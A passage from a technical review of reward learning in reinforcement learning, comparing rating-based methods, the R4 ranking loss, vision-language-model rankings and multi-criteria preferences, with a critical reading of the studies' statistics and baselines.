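Suppose there are five grades with equal intervals, and $k$ is 30. A clip in the middle grade (0.4 to 0.6) has a loss of 0.48 if its return is 0.50 and 0.67 if its return is 0.58. Both returns lie in the correct interval, but training still pulls the second towards 0.50. White and colleagues describe the midpoint of each interval as the best value, but for the lowest and highest grades the formula favours the ends of the scale, 0 and 1. In every grade, the loss pulls all the clips towards a single value, although the judge never said they were equally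 good.

### Tests of the first rating method

White and colleagues compared their method with PEBBLE over ten runs, using scripted teachers. Their method did better than PEBBLE on Walker when it used five or six grades, and on Quadruped when it used two or three. More grades made it worse on Quadruped. When one of the researchers graded clips of the Cheetah robot, three to seven grades worked better than two or eight.

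They also recruited 20 people with no experience of the tasks. Each person spent 30 minutes grading clips as good or bad and 30 minutes comparing pairs, in random order. Agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons on Cheetah, and at least as well on Swimmer. Participants gave an average of 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. They found ratings less demanding but liked the two methods equally.

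Later work found the method hard to train reliably. Rose, White and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning*, report that it can be sensitive to its settings. Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, traced some of the instability to uneven grades. Early in training nearly every clip is bad, so a batch may contain only one grade, which makes it hard to place the boundaries between grades. They included every grade in each batch. They also switched to a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, because the model that supplied their grades sometimes graded clips wrongly. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) combines predicting grades with regression on them as numbers, and learns how much weight to give each.

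### How R4 compares ranks with grades

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use only the order of the grades. Their method, Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4), draws one trajectory from each grade, predicts the returns and ranks them from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. If the reward model is right, each trajectory's rank equals its grade. The loss is the average squared difference:

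$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\big(\hat\rho(\tau_i)-c(\tau_i)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\rho(\tau_i)$ is the predicted rank of trajectory $\tau_i$ and $c(\tau_i)$ is its grade.

Suppose three trajectories have grades 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. It has put the best one in the right place and swapped the other two, so the loss is

$$\frac{(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2}{3}=\frac23.$$

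R4 repeats the draw 64 times for each update of the reward model. Each draw contains one trajectory of each grade, so rare grades count as much as common ones. This avoids the imbalance that Luu and colleagues had to correct.

Ordinary ranks cannot train a network, because they stay constant while the returns change and then jump when two returns cross. R4 therefore uses "soft" ranks, which change gradually. It computes them with an operator that Mathieu Blondel and colleagues published in 2020. For two trajectories, the standard form of the operator produces ranks whose difference is the gap between the returns divided by a constant $\lambda$, capped at 1. With $\lambda=1$, returns of 2.0 and 2.2 receive ranks of 0.4 and 0.6, and returns of 2 and 5 receive ranks of 0 and 1.

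The loss therefore reaches zero once the returns are in the right order and neighbouring ones are at least $\lambda$ apart. Larger gaps do not change the loss, so trajectories in the same grade can keep different returns. But soft ranks also stop changing when two returns are in the wrong order by more than $\lambda$. The loss is then high but provides no gradient to correct the mistake, so $\lambda$ has to suit the scale of the returns. R4 does away with boundaries between grades but still requires a choice of $\lambda$. On a double-pendulum balancing task, 83% of runs with $\lambda$ between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

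### What the theorem guarantees

Kharyal and colleagues call a reward function feasible if it gives every trajectory a higher return than all trajectories with lower grades. They prove that the set of functions that minimise R4's loss is *complete*, meaning it includes every feasible function, and *minimal*, meaning it includes no others.

The proof is short. If a reward function is feasible, the ranks in every draw match the grades, so the loss is zero. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every possible draw, no two trajectories with different grades can be in the wrong order, because some draw would contain both of them.

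The theorem assumes that the grades are noise-free, meaning that a fixed hidden reward determines each trajectory's return and the grade depends only on which interval contains that return. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the hidden reward and that the ranking operator gives exact ranks. A second version allows each rank to be wrong by up to 0.41 with four grades and 0.31 with ten.

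White and colleagues' loss lacks this guarantee. If the true returns within a grade differ, the true reward may not minimise the loss, because the loss is lower when all the returns in that grade equal the favoured value. A count of the pairs in the wrong order would have the same guarantee and the same set of solutions as R4's loss, but it cannot train a network by gradient descent.

The theorem also covers only the graded trajectories. The faulty reward in the spoon example would be among the solutions if every recorded attempt had ended in front of the face.

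### Fixed grades, with only the loss changed

Kharyal and colleagues first tested R4 on grades collected before training. They call this setting offline, although the agent still acts in the environment while it learns from the finished reward, as in T-REX. A scripted teacher graded trajectories from a SAC agent by their ground-truth returns, using four grades for Reacher and the double pendulum and six for Half-Cheetah. They then ran the same training procedure with either R4's loss or White and colleagues' loss, using five seeds for each.

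The table gives average final returns. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two losses were equally good. The last column shows the same test applied to the area under the learning curve, which is larger when an agent learns quickly.

| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | p, final return | p, area under curve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | −19.9 | −39.1 | 0.040 | 0.053 |
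| Double pendulum | 9,212 | 8,486 | 0.311 | 0.002 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,638 | 1,746 | 0.067 | 0.015 |

R4 had the better average on both measures in every task, and the difference was significant at the paper's 0.05 threshold on one measure per task. The Reacher result would not be significant if the threshold were lowered to 0.025 to correct for testing two measures. Because only the loss differed, this comparison is still the clearest evidence that ranking works better than fitting intervals.

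R4 also tolerated more grading errors than the older method. On the double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues randomly moved some trajectories up or down by one grade. R4 did about as well with 80% of the grades changed as the older method did with 10%. These errors are mild, since no trajectory moved from the worst grade to the best.

### Online tests against four rivals

In the online tests, the teacher graded 50-step segments while the agent trained. The tests compared R4 with White and colleagues' method and with three methods that learn from pairs: PEBBLE and two of its successors, SURF and QPA. The table shows average final returns on six tasks, with five runs per method.

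| Task | R4 | White and colleagues | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Walker, walking | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, standing | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walking | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, running | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with four other methods on each task, so they divided the usual threshold by four and required a p-value below 0.0125. By this standard, they report that R4 achieved higher final returns than all four methods on four tasks and learned faster on three. Their results for the area under the learning curve support the claim of faster learning on only one task, the standing humanoid. On the running cheetah, for example, the p-value against PEBBLE is 0.027.

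The tests of final returns also appear to overstate the sample size. The reported p-values match a calculation with 50 values per method instead of five, presumably because each run contributed several scores. Scores from the same run are not independent, since they share a seed and a reward model. For the walking task on Walker, the reported p-value against QPA is 0.005, but with the same averages and spreads and only five values per method, it would be about 0.4. R4's lead over QPA on that task could easily be chance, though its advantage on the humanoid is too large for the sample size to matter.

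The results for the learned rewards were also mixed. R4's reward was the closest to the ground-truth reward on the walking Walker and the humanoid, as measured by the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. On the running cheetah, R4 scored 0.60 and PEBBLE scored 0.88, although R4 trained the better agent. Each reward was scored on trajectories from training, so the two scores may be based on different behaviour.

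### Whether the comparison was fair

Every method received the same number of labels, which favoured the methods tested against R4. A rating requires the teacher to watch one clip and a comparison requires two, so teachers who compared pairs saw twice as many clips and would also have needed more time. At the speeds in White and colleagues' study, 100 ratings take about seven minutes and 100 comparisons about eleven and a half.

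R4 had the advantage of more detailed labels. Its scripted teacher began with up to 17 grades and later merged them into about ten. Choosing among 17 grades can convey up to 4.1 bits, while choosing the better of two clips conveys at most one. The teacher also applied all the grade boundaries without error, which would be very hard for a person. White and colleagues' expert did worse with eight grades than with seven.

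R4 collected more ratings early in training and fewer later. It took a third of its queries from the top 30% of the latest 50 trajectories, ranked by predicted return, and the rest from the other 70%. Half of the time it showed a random segment of the chosen trajectory, and otherwise the segment with the highest predicted return. The methods compared with R4 used their default settings, with queries at a constant rate.

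Kharyal and colleagues reply that giving the competing methods R4's schedule and sampling left their performance about the same or made it worse. They also removed both features from R4 on three tasks, and it did about as well on two of them. Either feature alone was enough to maintain R4's performance. The schedule and sampling therefore explain little of R4's lead on most of these tasks.

This does not show that the defaults were the best settings for the competing methods. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Muslimani and Taylor had changed how often PEBBLE receives feedback, because its original settings were designed for a much larger feedback budget. A schedule designed for R4 may worsen PEBBLE's performance even if a different schedule would improve it.

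An ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on all the pairs that the grades imply would have been a more informative baseline. It would have received the same labels as R4, so any difference in results would have come from the loss. None of the four baselines was trained this way. The online results therefore support R4 as a complete system, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from its loss and how much from asking for detailed grades.

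### Eight people with their own scales

Kharyal and colleagues also tested R4 with eight people, seven of whom graded Reacher trajectories and six Hopper trajectories. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings per person for each task. Participants chose their own scales, which had between 4 and 12 grades. R4 can handle these different scales because it uses only the order of the grades, whereas White and colleagues' method had performed worse when the number of grades was unsuitable.

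In an earlier pilot, five people, two of them authors of the paper, graded trajectories of the Reacher arm. They used some grades much more often than others, and the true returns of trajectories with different grades overlapped substantially. R4 still trained better agents from these grades than the older loss did, and on average its results were close to those with simulated grades. In the larger study, however, R4's results with human and simulated grades still differed.

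The participants reported a low workload, and the conference summary of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* describes the task as "easy and low-stress", although the first three participants did not complete the workload survey. The study shows that people can rate trajectories comfortably, but it did not have anyone compare pairs of trajectories, so the evidence that rating is easier than comparing comes from White and colleagues.

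Pooling ratings is also risky because each person uses their own scale. One person's 3 may mean the same as another's 5, so a combined dataset can rank trajectories in the wrong order even if each person rated consistently. Kharyal and colleagues warn researchers who use their data to allow for this.

### How often researchers test with other people

Even a study with eight people is more human testing than many methods in this field have received. A survey of 45 studies in Muslimani and Taylor's 2024 paper found that fewer than half of the preference-learning algorithms proposed between 2012 and 2024 were tested with people other than their authors. They included the survey to explain why they tested their own method with 16 participants.

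They searched Google and looked through papers that cite Christiano and colleagues or PEBBLE. They left out papers available only as preprints, work on language models and purely theoretical work. Of the 45 entries on their list, 22 (49%) have outside participants.

Correcting one entry in the survey's list would reverse that majority. Metcalf and colleagues (2023) appears on both sides of the list. The survey also counts RIME among the methods without outside participants, although Cheng and colleagues had five students use it to teach a robot a backflip. B-Pref is in the same group, but it is a benchmark rather than a new algorithm. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than "fewer than half".

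The survey's other findings do not depend on such a narrow margin. Only 41% of the studies with outside participants included non-experts, and none described participants' backgrounds well enough to show whom the results might apply to. Of the 22 entries, 18 state how many people took part. Their median was 19 participants, more than twice as many as in the R4 study.

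## Full rankings from a vision-language model

R4 derives rankings from grades that a judge gives to one trajectory at a time. A judge can also rank several behaviours together. Each extra option takes a person more time and attention, but a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, can rank five images in a single call. This raises the questions of whether a reward model learns more from a ranking than from a pair, and whether it should fit the ranking whole or break it into pairs.

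### Ranking three options or choosing the best of five

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) compared full rankings with single choices, using simulated answers. The reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane. Each query showed the simulated judge three or five trajectories. In one version, the judge picked only the best. In the other, it ranked them all, and the learner used the Plackett-Luce probability. The researchers ran each version eight times on a driving task and on Lunar Lander, with 25 queries per run, and measured how closely the learned weights matched the true ones.

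Full rankings did significantly better with both three and five options. Ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five. This is plausible, because three options have six possible orders, while a choice among five has five possible answers.

However, the gain is per query, and a person takes longer to give a ranking than to make a single choice. The 15 people in the paper's user study only compared two trajectories at a time, so the study doesn't show how much longer ranking takes. The simulation also didn't break the rankings into pairs, so it addresses only the first question. Palan and colleagues put their code in the supplementary material.

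### What the theory predicts

Zhu and colleagues proved that whole rankings are more efficient than rank-breaking, assuming a linear reward, many short rankings and a judge who follows the Plackett-Luce model exactly. In their simulations of 10 to 500 rankings with three features, the whole-ranking fit had the smaller error as the data grew, and the gap was larger with nine options than with four.

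For short rankings, the whole-ranking fit has only a small predicted advantage over rank-breaking. If all the options are equally good, the large-sample variances of the two fits imply that the whole-ranking fit needs 4% fewer rankings of three options for the same precision, 6% fewer of four and 8% fewer of five. An experiment would need many runs to detect such a saving in an agent's success rate. With limited data, it is unclear which fit is more accurate. Zhu and colleagues' error bound for whole rankings contains a factor of $K^2$ that their bound for rank-breaking lacks, although they suspect that a better proof would remove it.

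These results compare two ways to fit the same rankings, and do not show that longer rankings help. Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that they can. In their setting, the learner faces a randomly drawn situation in each round and picks up to $K$ actions for the judge to rank. The reward is again linear in $d$ known features, and the judge again follows Plackett-Luce. If the learner picks the actions with the greatest average uncertainty and always shows $K$ of them, then after $T$ rounds its policy falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order

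$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{KT}},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Going from two options to five therefore cuts the number of rounds needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 2.5. Since $KT$ is the total number of options shown, a ranking of five counts for as much as two and a half separate pairs, far fewer than the ten pairs it implies. Lee and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than order $d/(K\sqrt T)$, which leaves room for a somewhat larger benefit.

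The guarantee holds for both ways of fitting, but only once $T$ is large. For smaller $T$, a second term matters, and it is larger for whole rankings than for rank-breaking by a factor of order $K^4$, or 625 with five options. Rank-breaking also makes it easier to pick the actions, because it avoids averaging over the orders that the judge might give. Lee and colleagues approximate that average in the whole-ranking version.

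They give that approximation as the reason rank-breaking did better in their simulation. With five options, 200 rounds and 20 runs, the final shortfall was 0.02 for rank-breaking and 0.04 for whole rankings. When the learner picked its options at random, the shortfalls were 0.07 and 0.08, so the choice of options mattered more than the fitting method. The simulation used single actions instead of trajectories. Pairs also did better than a listwise loss on most of LiRE's robot tasks, though that loss was not Plackett-Luce.

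### Two calls per pair in RL-VLM-F

Vision-language models were first used to judge pairs. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) built on PEBBLE and replaced its teacher with Gemini-Pro, or with GPT-4V for a cloth-folding task. Each comparison is between two single images and takes two calls to the model. In the first call, the model describes both images and compares them with the goal, which the user states in a phrase such as "to open the drawer". In the second, it converts this text into a label: 0 if the text favours the first image, 1 if it favours the second, or −1 if it is inconclusive or reports no difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.

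Wang and colleagues tested their method on seven tasks with five seeds each. On six tasks, their agents did at least as well as those trained on error-free preference labels. The vision-language model made fewer mistakes and gave fewer unsure answers as the difference in progress between the two images grew. Using one call to the model instead of two lowered the success rate on three of four tasks.

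On every task, asking the vision-language model to score each image from 0 to 1 worked worse than asking it for preferences. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on those scores predicted 0 throughout, probably because nearly all the scores were 0. Luu and colleagues later argued that grades make better use of a vision-language model than pairwise preferences do, but they had to correct for a similar imbalance in the grades.

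Wang and colleagues publish their full prompts and query schedule and link to a website with videos. These details let other researchers rebuild the method, as the next study did with some changes.

### Ranking three, four or five images

Katkuri and colleagues published the first study, to their knowledge, that trains a Plackett-Luce reward model on rankings from a vision-language model. Their August 2026 paper uses three Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm opens a drawer, closes a door or presses a button. Training lasts 100,000 steps, divided into 200 rounds of 500 steps. In the first 18 rounds, the agent explores for novelty, as in PEBBLE. Each later round has five stages:

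1. The agent attempts the task once, and the system stores an image of every step.
2. The system draws four groups of $K$ images at random from everything stored so far, where $K$ is 3, 4 or 5.
3. GPT-5.6 Luna ranks each group from best to worst by progress on the task. The prompt requires a complete order even if the differences are subtle.
4. The reward model trains on all the rankings collected so far, and the system recomputes the stored rewards.
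5. The agent trains on these rewards with SAC.

The study has three controls. The first breaks rankings of the same length into pairs, so it tests only the fitting method. The second compares one pair per call. The third is RL-VLM-F with its two calls per pair, run in the same loop and with the same model as the other methods.

Each method evaluated four groups or pairs per round, for a total of 728. This took 728 calls for every method except RL-VLM-F, which made 1,456. Katkuri and colleagues call their budget conservative. Its rate is about the same as in the original RL-VLM-F, which compared 40 pairs every 4,000 steps, but the original continued for much longer, with a limit of 20,000 pairs per Meta-World task.

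The system discards invalid rankings and pairs without a preference, but the paper does not report how many were discarded. RL-VLM-F may have trained on fewer labels than the other methods, because its prompt lets the model answer that it is unsure.

### Success rates by task and ranking size

The table shows final success rates in per cent and their standard errors. Each rate is averaged over five seeds, with 20 test episodes per seed. The last row is the paper's "oracle", presumably an agent trained on the ground-truth reward.

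| Method | Images per judgement | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Whole rankings | 3 | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Whole rankings | 4 | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Whole rankings | 5 | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 3 | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 4 | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| Rankings broken into pairs | 5 | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |
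| Single pairs, one call | 2 | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| RL-VLM-F, two calls | 2 | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| Oracle | – | 86 ± 10 | 100 ± 0 | 88 ± 8 |

On the drawer task, most methods scored about as well as the oracle, so the results do little to distinguish them. On the other two tasks, every learned reward scored far below the oracle.

Katkuri and colleagues emphasise that on each task at least one size of whole ranking performed about as well as the other methods or better. But this compares the best of three attempts with a single attempt with each pairwise method. On the door task, whole rankings of five lead single pairs by 15 points. Given the standard errors, if the three ranking sizes were equally good, the best would still score about 14 points above their common average by chance. With the best size chosen for each task, whole rankings average 60% and rankings broken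 into pairs average 62%. Averaged over all sizes and tasks, whole rankings score 52%, broken ones 54% and single pairs 55%.

The comparison between whole and broken rankings is the best controlled, because both use the same ranking size, number of calls and seeds. Only one of the nine differences had a p-value below 0.05. Whole rankings scored 26% and broken ones 7% on the button task with five images (p = 0.045). Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result 37% of the time even if there were no real differences. Katkuri and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, which raised the p-value to 0.405.

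Five seeds are too few to detect a small difference on one task. On the door task with four images, the gap needed to exceed about 50 points to be significant. Across all 45 matched pairs of runs, those that used whole rankings scored 1.7 points lower on average, with a standard error of about 5 points. A large advantage for either way of fitting is therefore unlikely on these tasks, but a small one like the theory predicts is still possible.

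Longer rankings also gave no clear gain over pairs. Broken into pairs, 728 rankings of five images yield 7,280 comparisons, ten times as many as the single-pair method had. Yet the two methods tied on the drawer task, and single pairs did much better on the button task. This may be because five random images often include some that look almost the same, and the prompt requires the model to rank them anyway.

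### Fewer calls and better-chosen images

A ranking could still be worth using if it replaced several calls. Katkuri and colleagues tested this on the drawer task with one ranking of three images per round, or 182 calls per run. Whole rankings succeeded 49% of the time and broken ones 55%, compared with 89% for single pairs with 728 calls. The researchers note that whole rankings matched or beat RL-VLM-F on two of the five seeds, but on the other three they scored 0%, 15% and 65%, while RL-VLM-F scored 100% on all three. The experiment also lacks the most useful control, a single pair per round, so it can't show whether one ranking teaches more than one pair for the same number of calls.

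The choice of images affected success much more than the ranking size or the fitting method. With one ranking of three images per round, random images gave an average success rate of 27% over the first three seeds. Picking images from different stages of the task raised the average to 93%, about the same as RL-VLM-F reached with eight times as many calls. This fits the theory of Lee and colleagues, whose guarantee requires the learner to choose its options rather than draw them at random. But the result comes from three seeds on the easiest task, and the pairwise methods were not tested with images picked this way, which might have improved them just as much.

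### What a single image leaves out

Both RL-VLM-F and the listwise study compare single images, not trajectories, so the return in the Plackett-Luce formula is the reward of one state. This avoids the temporal credit assignment problem, because each judgement applies to the state in the picture. It also limits the method to goals visible in a still image. For example, a picture of an open drawer doesn't show whether the arm opened it smoothly or slammed into it.

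The prompts also contain some of the designer's knowledge. For the button task, the prompt tells the model to rank images mainly by the visible length of the shaft between the button and its box, with shorter being better. This is close to a reward function written in words. Katkuri and colleagues also needed several trials to find suitable tasks and camera positions, because the models they tried struggled with grasping and with changes of view. In preliminary tests, the smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct produced no successful policies. The success rates therefore apply to tasks chosen partly because the model could judge them. Katkuri and colleagues promise to release their code but give no link.

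### Several criteria for each pair

A judge can also provide more information about a pair by answering several questions about it. Choi and colleagues suggested a separate ranked list for each criterion, and *MAPL* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to pairs. Its judge, the language model GPT-5-mini, receives trajectories of a four-legged robot as sampled states instead of images. It compares each pair separately on how well the robot keeps to the commanded speed, how stable it is and how smoothly it moves. The reward model learns a score for each criterion with the Bradley-Terry loss and adds the scores using hand-set weights.

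The agent's reward is the change in this total score from one step to the next. Comparisons leave a constant offset in the score undetermined, and taking the difference cancels it. Without this subtraction, MAPL learned more slowly and finished with much worse policies.

With 500 pairs of trajectories, MAPL matched or beat a hand-written expert reward on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles in simulation, averaged over five seeds. Chen and colleagues used the same prompts for every terrain but gave smoothness more weight on stairs and obstacles, so they still did some tuning by hand. In a separate test with three seeds, using all three criteria gave nearly twice the return of using the best two.

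Chen and colleagues also measured how often the language model agreed with the expert reward on 100 pairs:

| How the model judged each pair | Overall | Speed | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One overall judgement | 63% | – | – | – |
| Three judgements from one prompt | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, each asked several times | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses the full expert reward as the standard, while the others use only the part of that reward for each criterion. The last two rows are comparable, but they differ in both the prompts and the number of times the model answered. Repeated answers probably made little difference to the final policy, since agents trained with one answer per judgement reached nearly the same return as those trained with several.

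LAPP, the main competing method, learns from a single overall judgement. The published version adds its learned reward to a hand-written one, but Chen and colleagues removed the hand-written part to make the comparison equal. Without it, LAPP failed to train useful policies. This shows that the learned reward was not enough on its own, but it is little evidence of how well the published method works. MAPL's main text does not link to code.
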